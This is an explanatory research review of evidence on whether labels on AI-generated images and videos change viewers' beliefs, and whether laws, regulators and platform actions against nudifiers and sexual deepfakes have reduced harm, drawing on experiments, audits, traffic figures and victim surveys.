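Labels make people less likely to believe a fake picture or video, but many still let it affect their opinion of the person shown, even when they accept that it is fake. A plain "AI-generated" label usually has a small effect on belief and often none on sharing. If a platform labels only some fakes, viewers may trust unlabelled pictures slightly more. There is much less evidence on whether labels help the person shown, and it suggests that they hardly help someone depicted in a fake nude.

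### A confession that viewers knew was fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official appeared to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had used face-swap software to put a different man's face on the actor. In the third, British viewers watched an AI-generated vegan influencer confess to eating meat.

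Some participants first read a warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term. In the second experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the fake without a warning (86%) thought Carter was guilty because of what the video showed. Among those who read this warning, 16 of 34 (47%) did. A control group watched a version in which a slot machine drowned out the confession, and 10% of them thought the video showed he was guilty. Compared with that group, the warning removed about half of the video's effect.

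Some of the 47% may not have believed the warning, so the researchers looked separately at viewers who had seen a warning and said the video was a deepfake. In the three experiments, 54%, 45% and 50% of these viewers still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty. These groups were small, with 30 to 52 people in each.

The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the experiments. Carter was a fictional man in a fake video within an invented story, so some participants may have treated his confession as part of the plot. Nothing in their written explanations suggested this, and they could have answered "impossible to say". But people may be more careful when a real colleague's reputation is at stake.

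The second experiment also tested a general warning that deepfake videos exist. The warning made viewers less sure of Carter's guilt, even when they watched a real video of the actor confessing, but it did not make them more likely to think the video was fake. A false warning on the real video cut the share of viewers who relied on it to find him guilty from 90% to 66%, so wrong labels can help people caught on camera in real videos.

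Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. In the video, an AI-generated witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made viewers less likely to think him guilty, but they still blamed him more than people who had seen no video. The second experiment added a voiceover describing the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover removed only about half of the effect that the video had with no warning and a respectable witness. The politician never appeared in the video, so a deepfake can also harm people whose faces it doesn't show.

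Both teams showed each warning by itself before the video began, and Spearing and colleagues kept theirs on screen for at least five seconds. A line of text in the corner of a picture is easier to overlook, so labels on social media may work less well.

### Which words work best?

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had a label in a small banner under the image, and others had no label.

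In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move the average viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23. In the second experiment, labelling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34.

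The labels had less effect on sharing. The plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on people's stated willingness to share the post in either experiment. In the first experiment, "Manipulated", "False" and a label calling the content "Artificial" all reduced willingness to share. The researchers measured intentions, not actual sharing, in late 2023, when many people knew little about AI images.

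In Germany, the label "Misleading" reduced belief in AI images about as much as "AI-generated" did. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each and asked whether the events in them had really happened. "AI-generated" reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations and "Misleading" by 0.28. The two labels may have been too similar to produce different results, because the small print under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the content. The researchers did not measure sharing.

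Other results conflict. *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments on political images, in which labels told viewers how an image was made but did not change how true they thought it was or how willing they were to engage with it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a study of 11,044 people, labels reduced belief in news posts and willingness to share them, even when the posts were true. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less so. That experiment tested scientific information rather than pictures of people, so it is weaker evidence about face editing.

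The labels in China's standard and the EU's optional icon use neutral words such as "generated", "synthesised" and "modified". These words probably affect viewers' beliefs less than "manipulated" or "false", but a tool can add them automatically because they describe only how it made the picture. Someone has to examine a picture's message before labelling it "misleading", and that label would be unfair to a joke film scene that fools nobody.

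A label can also explain why someone used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Li and Lu, who found that people responded better to AI-generated news images when the label gave the purpose as protecting privacy rather than saving money. AI images still reduced trust in the organisation compared with photographs. A newspaper that replaces a source's face could use the privacy label.

### Icons, detail and position

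A label's design seems to affect viewers' trust in the label more than their willingness to share the post. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, summarise an experiment in which Gamage and colleagues tested ten designs that varied in tone, colour and icons, position and detail. All ten led viewers to think that AI had generated or edited the content. Trust in the label depended on its design, but engagement with the post did not change.

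Adding detail to labels also had a limited effect in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people. Participants found more detailed labels more transparent but were no more or less likely to engage with the images. A platform could therefore name the tool and the type of edit without losing much engagement, though an experiment this small could easily miss a slight change.

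A label has no effect on people who don't notice it. Some participants in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues said they had missed the banner at first, even though they were looking at only one post. User tests of the EU's icon favoured the versions with words, but they measured how clear each version was, not whether it changed what people believed about a picture.

Most of these experiments recruited Americans or Europeans. Chinese viewers may respond differently because labels have been compulsory in China since September 2025. They may have learned to look for the labels, or they may have seen them so often that they ignore them.

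### Do unlabelled fakes gain credibility?

If some fakes are labelled, viewers may assume that unlabelled pictures are real. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and first studied it with fact-checkers' warnings. Pawelczyk and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which unflagged headlines gained about a third as much credibility as flagged ones lost. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

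Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the effect on images by labelling three of the six AI images that each participant in the labelled groups saw. On a scale from 0 to 100, the perceived authenticity of labelled images fell by about 9.1 points, while that of unlabelled images rose by 1.9. The rise was clearer for real photos (2.4 points) than for unlabelled AI images (1.1 points, which could be chance), so this is weak evidence that labelling some AI images makes unlabelled ones seem more authentic.

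*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that unlabelled content seemed more authentic when only some posts carried labels. In *It Works When It Works*, seeing labels made unlabelled AI images seem more authentic, but it also made people more suspicious of images in general. Because these effects offset each other, the total effect on the unlabelled AI images was close to zero.

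Labelling every AI image would not solve the whole problem. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the posts had AI images and half had real photos, and half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw labels on all the AI images. A second group saw labels on two thirds of the AI images and, wrongly, on a third of the real photos. A control group saw no labels.

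People rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photos. They seem to have judged whether a claim was true by whether its image had a label. Someone could exploit this by posting a real photo of a colleague with an invented caption, since the photo would not get an AI label.

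#### How much depends on the share of fakes with labels?

The German results allow a rough calculation of when labels do more good than harm. We assume that every labelled fake loses 9.1 points of perceived authenticity and every unlabelled fake gains 1.9, whatever share carries a label. We also assume that one picture in ten is fake and that no real picture is labelled.

| Share of fakes with a label | Average change in perceived authenticity of all fakes | Chance that an unlabelled picture is fake |
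|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 points | 9.1% |
| 33% | −1.7 points | 6.9% |
| 61% | −4.8 points | 4.2% |
| 90% | −8.0 points | 1.1% |

Under these assumptions, labels reduce average belief in fakes if more than about 17% of fakes are labelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of deepfakes on sensitive subjects, which is above that level. But even at that rate, a viewer who took every unlabelled picture as real would be wrong 6.9% of the time, only a little less than the 10% of all pictures that are fake.

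The size of the gain probably depends on the share of fakes that are labelled, which the calculation ignores. People who rarely see labels have little reason to infer anything from a missing one. As labels become more common, people may trust unlabelled pictures more, but that trust will also be better justified.

A more serious problem is that the average combines harmless and harmful fakes. Honest users leave the label on a joke, but fraudsters crop it out or choose a tool that doesn't add one. Labels could then lower average belief in fakes while making the most harmful ones more convincing.

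Labels on authentic pictures could help. In the earlier experiments on headlines, labelling true stories "Verified" removed the advantage that unflagged stories had gained. YouTube already tells viewers when signed metadata confirm that a camera recorded a video. This notice confirms only where the footage came from, so someone could still add a false caption.

### What does a label do for the depicted person?

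Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults. Labelling non-pornographic deepfakes as fictional made them seem substantially less wrong to participants, but the same label made no such difference for non-consensual pornographic deepfakes. Participants considered the pornographic videos extremely harmful, and most wanted criminal penalties for the people who make them.

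A label addresses the deception of viewers but not the wrong done to the person shown, and the results fit this distinction. Kugler and Pace conclude that American courts should treat bans on pornographic deepfakes like bans on sharing real intimate images, instead of relying on defamation law, which covers false statements.

Their participants judged how wrong a video was but did not say how they would treat the woman in it. The experiments on confessions come closer to measuring that. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, viewers who had read the warning still considered Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did. A manager who knows that a nude is fake might similarly think less of the colleague it shows, but this is a guess, because a fake nude, unlike a confession, gives no reason to blame the person.

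Correcting a belief may not repair a reputation. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which fact-checks made people less likely to think a deepfake was real but did not reverse the damage to their feelings about the politician. Most of those negative feelings faded within a week. A private person's reputation may recover more slowly if colleagues keep sharing the picture or if strangers have no other impression of that person.

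No study appears to have compared the experiences of people shown in labelled and unlabelled sexual deepfakes, so claims that labels protect victims appear to have no direct evidence. Researchers could not ethically create such images of people without their consent, but they could interview victims whose pictures did or did not carry a label. They could also show viewers a mild, labelled fake of a consenting actor and ask them to assess the actor.

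### What labels can still do

Labels are most useful for pictures like the fake advertisement, where the harm depends on customers believing the colleague recommends the product. If millions of people see the advertisement, even a small drop in belief could prevent some purchases. None of the experiments described here tested this directly, but Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in an experiment with 2,870 British adults. People who thought a news photo was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photo was real. But many people misremembered where the photo came from, and labels did little to correct them.

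The same reaction could hurt an honest advertiser. If the colleague really likes the product and agrees to an AI-made scene, some customers may still take the label to mean the recommendation is false. The advertiser could reduce that risk by saying that the colleague approved the picture.

People also want labels. Three quarters of the participants Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked would like to see them on social media, and The Dais' *Human or AI* reports that 82% of Canadian residents want platforms to label deepfakes and other synthetic media. This demand is a reason to provide labels, but it isn't evidence that they protect anyone. Viewers who expect too much from labels may check less for themselves.

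Machine-readable marks are also useful regardless of how viewers react. Investigators can use them to trace a picture to the tool that made it, and platforms can use them to find out which tools are producing abusive pictures. If the colleague's manager thinks the nude is real, an intact mark is stronger evidence than the colleague's denial. Such evidence may matter more as fakes improve. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, most warned viewers who recognised the fake pointed to something in the video itself, such as visual defects, and fewer than half mentioned the warning.

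## Have the rules reduced the harm?

There is no good evidence yet that the rules have reduced the number of people harmed. In the most careful study, sexual deepfakes increased on three large websites after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the best-known site for them closed. The evidence is more encouraging where a regulator or company made a particular tool harder to use, as in Australia and on X. Most other published figures do not show whether harm has fallen, because researchers collected them only once or counted something different each time.

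### What would count as evidence?

To show that a rule worked, researchers need to measure harm before and after it took effect. They also need to compare the result with a place or group the rule did not apply to, because harm can change for other reasons. AI tools keep getting better and cheaper, so fake nudes could become more common even if a law prevented many of them. Researchers also have to check whether users moved to other tools or sites.

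The best measure of harm would be the number of people depicted without their consent, but researchers can't count them all because some pictures never leave private phones. They use substitutes such as visits to nudifiers, forum posts and survey answers. Visits are a rough measure because a visitor may make fifty pictures or none.

### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed?

MrDeepfakes was the best-known website for sexual deepfakes. According to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. Its operators closed it permanently in early May 2025, after a service provider dropped them. The US House had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, but nobody has confirmed a link between the two events.

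Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether the vote and the closure together reduced activity elsewhere. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on the anonymous forum 4chan and on two large, unnamed pornography sites. They compared each section devoted to fakes with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site. They chose the weights so that this average matched the fakes section's weekly posts before the vote. Any gap between the two after the vote is the estimated effect.

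Every clear gap was an increase:

| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra new contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown; users are anonymous |

Two other sections of Site B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no clear change. Of 1,000 opening posts the researchers read from the 4chan section, 86% asked other users to make a sexual fake. Most seemed to concern private people, including girlfriends, classmates and co-workers.

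To check whether chance could explain the gaps, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. The sections in the table always showed the sharpest break. By chance, that would happen one time in 27 on Site A and one time in ten on 4chan, which had only ten sections to compare.

Unless MrDeepfakes was far busier near the end than on average, users leaving it can't account for most of the new posts. The site had fewer than 49,000 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, and Site A alone gained more than five times that many a week.

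Better AI is an obvious possible explanation for the increase in fakes. The comparison sections contained mostly ordinary pornography, so an improved image generator would increase the number of fakes without much effect on those sections. The timing also makes the vote's effect hard to isolate. Activity on Site A began to rise in mid-March, around a British deadline for platforms to assess illegal content, and 4chan was offline for 11 days just before the vote. On Site B, users choose their own tags, and a picture tagged "AI-generated" may not show a real person.

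Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure mainly moved activity to other sites. Their data are strong evidence against a large, quick deterrent effect but weaker evidence that the two events caused the increase. The study ended eight months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours, so it cannot show whether that requirement works. They also did not count what disappeared with MrDeepfakes. Its closure must have helped at least the people whose videos nobody reposted.

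Earlier closures had similar results. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. In 2018 two large sites for sex advertising closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found more such advertisements within months, and more visitors to sites outside American jurisdiction.

### The first day of the EU's ban

Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz, of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, tested the ten most-visited nudifier sites, and the Greens cited the test in their press release. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the sites were reachable in both Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, about 6.3 million of them from the EU.

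The researchers tested the sites with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent woman, and none refused it because of its content. Eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude for free, though the press release counted five. At least two sites sent the picture to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The test proves that the tools were still available. It is weaker evidence that the sites had no safeguards, because the ban protects identifiable people and the face in the test picture was AI-generated. A site could in theory have accepted the picture because it recognised it as AI-made. That is unlikely, since the only safeguards the researchers could see were checkboxes and pop-up warnings, but the test cannot rule it out. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photos or let testers use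 pictures donated by real people.

A first-day test also cannot show whether a ban will work. Shultz complained that the ban was functioning "as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). Belgium and Croatia, like Austria, had not yet appointed an authority to enforce it. Germany had given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. But no agency can close a foreign website within hours, and Bot Mutiny reports that eight of the ten sites operate from outside the EU. The one site that was down was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

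The October figures will be more useful than the test because they provide a baseline. The sites received nearly 32 million visits from outside the EU that month. If EU visits halved by next October while visits from elsewhere stayed level, the ban would be the most likely cause. Some of the apparent fall would come from users hiding their country with a virtual private network (VPN). Researchers could also compare Germany with countries that appointed an authority late.

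### Fifty members of the European Parliament

In Agora's other audit, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on sites that host sexual deepfakes, "celebrity leaks" or intrusive photos of women in public life. They ran the search between 26 and 30 September 2026 and found 50 members, including the 22 on gateway pages. Forty-six of the 50 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

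The number 50 covers very different findings:

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images, live on the site | 8 |
| A "gateway" page that links to a nudifier beside the member's biography or portrait | 22 |
| A live page under the member's name with source material or a request for fakes | 11 |
| A search result whose content has gone or never existed | 37 |
| A search result from a site that authorities have removed | 26 |

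The rows add up to more than 50 because a member can appear in several. All eight members with live images were women. Eight is a minimum, because the researchers relied on Google's results and could not find pictures in private chats or on sites outside their list. Some of the other 42 members may never have appeared in a fake, since site owners sometimes put a politician's name on an empty page to attract visitors from search engines. The figure of 50 is therefore closer to a count of members whose names lead to such sites.

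The last row shows that Google still returned results from CFAKE.com for ten members nearly four months after American authorities seized the site in June 2026. The pictures were no longer at that address, but the results still tied the women's names to pornography. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove a site's results automatically once authorities have seized it.

This audit covers a single point in time before the ban, so it does not measure the ban's effect. Researchers could repeat it with the same names and sites to compare results from before and after the ban.

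### Visits to nudifiers

Several groups have published traffic estimates, but nobody has counted the same sites in the same way for long enough to show a trend.

| Period | What the researchers counted | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | 34 services (Graphika) | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites (Indicator) | Over 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Ten busiest sites (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | About 54 million visits a month |
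| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
| October 2026 | Ten most-visited sites (Mantzarlis) | Over 38 million visits |

The table does not reliably show whether visits rose or fell, because the sources counted different sets of sites. Comparing the second row with the last gives almost four times as many visits in a year, while starting from the third row gives a fall of almost 30%. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included face swappers and photo editors that can make sexual pictures, while Indicator tracked dedicated nudifiers. The research firm Graphika counted 34 services in 2023, so the institute's higher total for 181 sites may partly reflect a longer list.

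Traffic comparisons are safer when they cover the same list of sites. Visits to ten sites tracked by Indicator rose by 4% in the six months to October 2025, according to its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). San Francisco's lawsuit had closed ten other sites by June 2025. Some of their visitors may have moved to the tracked sites, but nobody has published the closed sites' traffic, so total visits across both groups could have risen or fallen.

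Clothoff's main web address received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. On 3 October, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the site's operator to stop processing Italian users' data. The order did not stop Clothoff's growth worldwide, but the total could hide a fall in Italy.

The ten busiest sites in the institute's survey received 3.1 million visits from Britain between December 2025 and February 2026, but there is no follow-up count. Creating a fake intimate image became an offence in England and Wales in February 2026, so a count from the following winter could show whether visits had fallen.

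#### Losing advertisements, logins and card payments

Pressure on the companies that serve nudifiers has had little visible effect on the supply of these tools. Meta sued the maker of the CrushAI apps in June 2025, but between 10 September and the end of that year Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudifying tools on Meta's services. In mid-2025, 53 of 85 nudifiers (62%) let visitors log in with a Google account, according to Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. In December 2026, eight of the ten largest nudifiers offered Google login.

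Payment companies have made it harder for operators to use their services, and operators have adapted. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process on 28 sites and found that some "pay by card" buttons led users to buy cryptocurrency. At least four sites accepted Telegram Stars, the messaging app's own currency, which users can buy through Apple's or Google's app store. One site with more than a million monthly visitors took 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruited "dealers", who accepted transfers through services such as Venmo and passed the money on. It promised them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

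These workarounds keep the business running, but they probably drive customers away. A teenager who would pay with two taps on a phone may not be willing to send money to a stranger. The institute did not measure how many visitors gave up at that point, which is needed to judge whether payment blocks work.

What researchers find in app stores depends heavily on their search terms. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) searched Apple's and Google's stores and found no apps specifically aimed at making nudes. Four months later, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found apps that could make them. The difference may be due to the search terms, or to developers who describe their apps as face swappers.

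### Surveys of victims

Surveys come closest to measuring harm because they ask people whether they have been victims. In the United States, 6% of 13- to 17-year-olds told Thorn, a child protection organisation, that someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, estimates that up to 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims. In some of those countries, that is one child in 25, Indicator reports. In a Save the Children survey in Spain, one young person in five said they had been targeted in this way before they turned 18, according to beSpacific's *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.

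The surveys covered different ages and probably recruited people and worded questions differently, so their results don't show that Spanish teenagers face three times the risk of American ones. Some victims may also not know that a picture exists, and some people may report one they only heard about.

None of these surveys compares the years before and after a rule. Even a repeated survey could miss a real improvement. Researchers would need random samples of about 8,200 teenagers each time to reliably detect a fall from 6% to 5%. They would also have to ask about the past year, because respondents asked whether something ever happened during childhood would still report pictures from 2024 long after a law had stopped new ones.

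### Why more reports can mean less harm

Hotlines and police forces publish figures more regularly, but a report depends on someone noticing the picture, knowing where to complain and expecting help. New laws and news coverage affect all of these, so reports can rise while harm falls. Suppose 1,000 people are victims in one year and 100 of them (10%) report it. A new law then reduces the number of victims to 800 and persuades 20% of them to report. The hotline receives 160 reports, 60% more than before, although there are 20% fewer victims.

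In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's monitoring sample, news coverage of sexual deepfakes rose from 3,307 posts in December 2025 to 18,510 in January 2026 because of Grok. Any increase in complaints in January could therefore reflect more deepfakes, more awareness or both.

One company's reports can also distort a national total. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child abuse material, received 67,000 reports involving AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been checking data for training AI models, so the increase is not evidence that users made 15 times as many abusive pictures.

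Chinese figures on impersonation and fraud also don't show whether harm has fallen. In August 2023 the Ministry of Public Security said police had solved 79 cases involving AI face-swapping and arrested 515 suspects. A higher number today could mean more fraud or better policing. The internet regulator's totals for deleted posts measure its own activity. No Chinese authority appears to publish yearly losses from face-swapping fraud, so nobody outside the government can tell whether compulsory labels have protected customers from fake endorsements.

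### How fast do platforms remove pictures?

Researchers apparently have no good measure of image removals since the American 48-hour rule, but they have one from before it, an audit of X. They uploaded 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people and reported half under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed the images reported under copyright far more quickly, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take get non consensual nudity removed online*. Techopedia adds that X removed all 25 of those images in about a day, but had removed none of the other 25 after three weeks.

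The audit suggests that a legal duty affects whether pictures are removed, because the pictures were similar and only the type of complaint differed. American copyright law exposes a platform to large claims if it ignores a valid notice, and in 2024 no federal law did the same for intimate images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act now has penalties, so removal should have become faster. Repeating the audit would test this, though 50 pictures on one site could not represent every platform.

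Since May 2026, researchers have checked only the platforms' reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a review of the forms on 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. Quick removal requires a form, but having one doesn't prove that anyone responds to reports. Complaints to the FTC won't show how often platforms act on reports either, because people whose reports succeed have no reason to complain.

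Platforms have the missing data. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges them to cover the Act in the transparency reports many already publish. Useful figures would include the number of requests, the share accepted and the typical time to removal. These figures would cover only pictures that victims had found, so removal could get faster even as the number of undiscovered pictures grew.

### Do bans only move users elsewhere?

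The strongest argument that new tools can replace those removed by law is that the models needed to build them remain available. Hugging Face lets people run many of the models it hosts in small web apps called Spaces. The research group AI Forensics tested Spaces that could edit images and found that only 3% moderated their output, The Next Web reports. Removing a branded nudifier leaves these models in place, and another operator can build a new site on them. At least two of the ten sites in the December test apparently already rely on an open model.

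The best evidence that rules can reduce the harm comes from Australia. In September 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, warned a British company about three nudifiers that together received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. According to eSafety, the company withdrew all three from the country that November. The Star's *Sites allowing AI-generated child abuse images taken offline in Australia* (2025) identifies the company as Itai Tech, which Ofcom had fined a week earlier.

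Some users evidently switched to other services. Australian visits to a nudifier run from Argentina rose sharply over the following months, to nearly 40,000 in March 2026, according to eSafety (2026). Even if all those visits came from former users of the three closed services, they would replace only 40% of the lost traffic. Other nudifiers may also have gained visits, but eSafety has not published a total for all nudifiers.

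The regulator then ordered a service with 50,000 monthly visits, probably the same one, to introduce age checks within 14 days. The service and two associated ones withdrew from Australia, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) dates the announcement to 26 June. By then, the seven most-used nudifiers in the country had either left or taken steps to comply. The threat of a fine of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars and removal from search results had influenced even companies with no Australian office.

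However, eSafety was enforcing rules that protect children from pornography, so services can comply by checking users' ages. The first three services have returned under a new owner with age checks. These should make it harder for a schoolboy to use the services on a classmate's photo, but an adult can still use them to make a nude of a colleague.

X's restrictions on Grok also seem to have reduced use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 public posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the two weeks around New Year. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, after Grok had largely stopped fulfilling such requests in public. Far fewer women now find an altered picture of themselves posted under their own photo. The restrictions cannot be credited with the whole decline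 in requests, because online crazes fade anyway and some users may have switched to Grok's private app or to a nudifier.

Both sides can be right about different users. People who act on impulse are likely to give up when a tool requires proof of age, disappears from search results or rejects their card. Those barriers matter much less to a regular user of 4chan, who can post a colleague's photo and wait for a stranger to make the nude for free. A ban reduces harm unless other tools replace all the lost use or the new places are worse for victims. Site A in the study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could be worse for victims because it does not appear to honour removal requests at all, so a picture posted there may stay up permanently.
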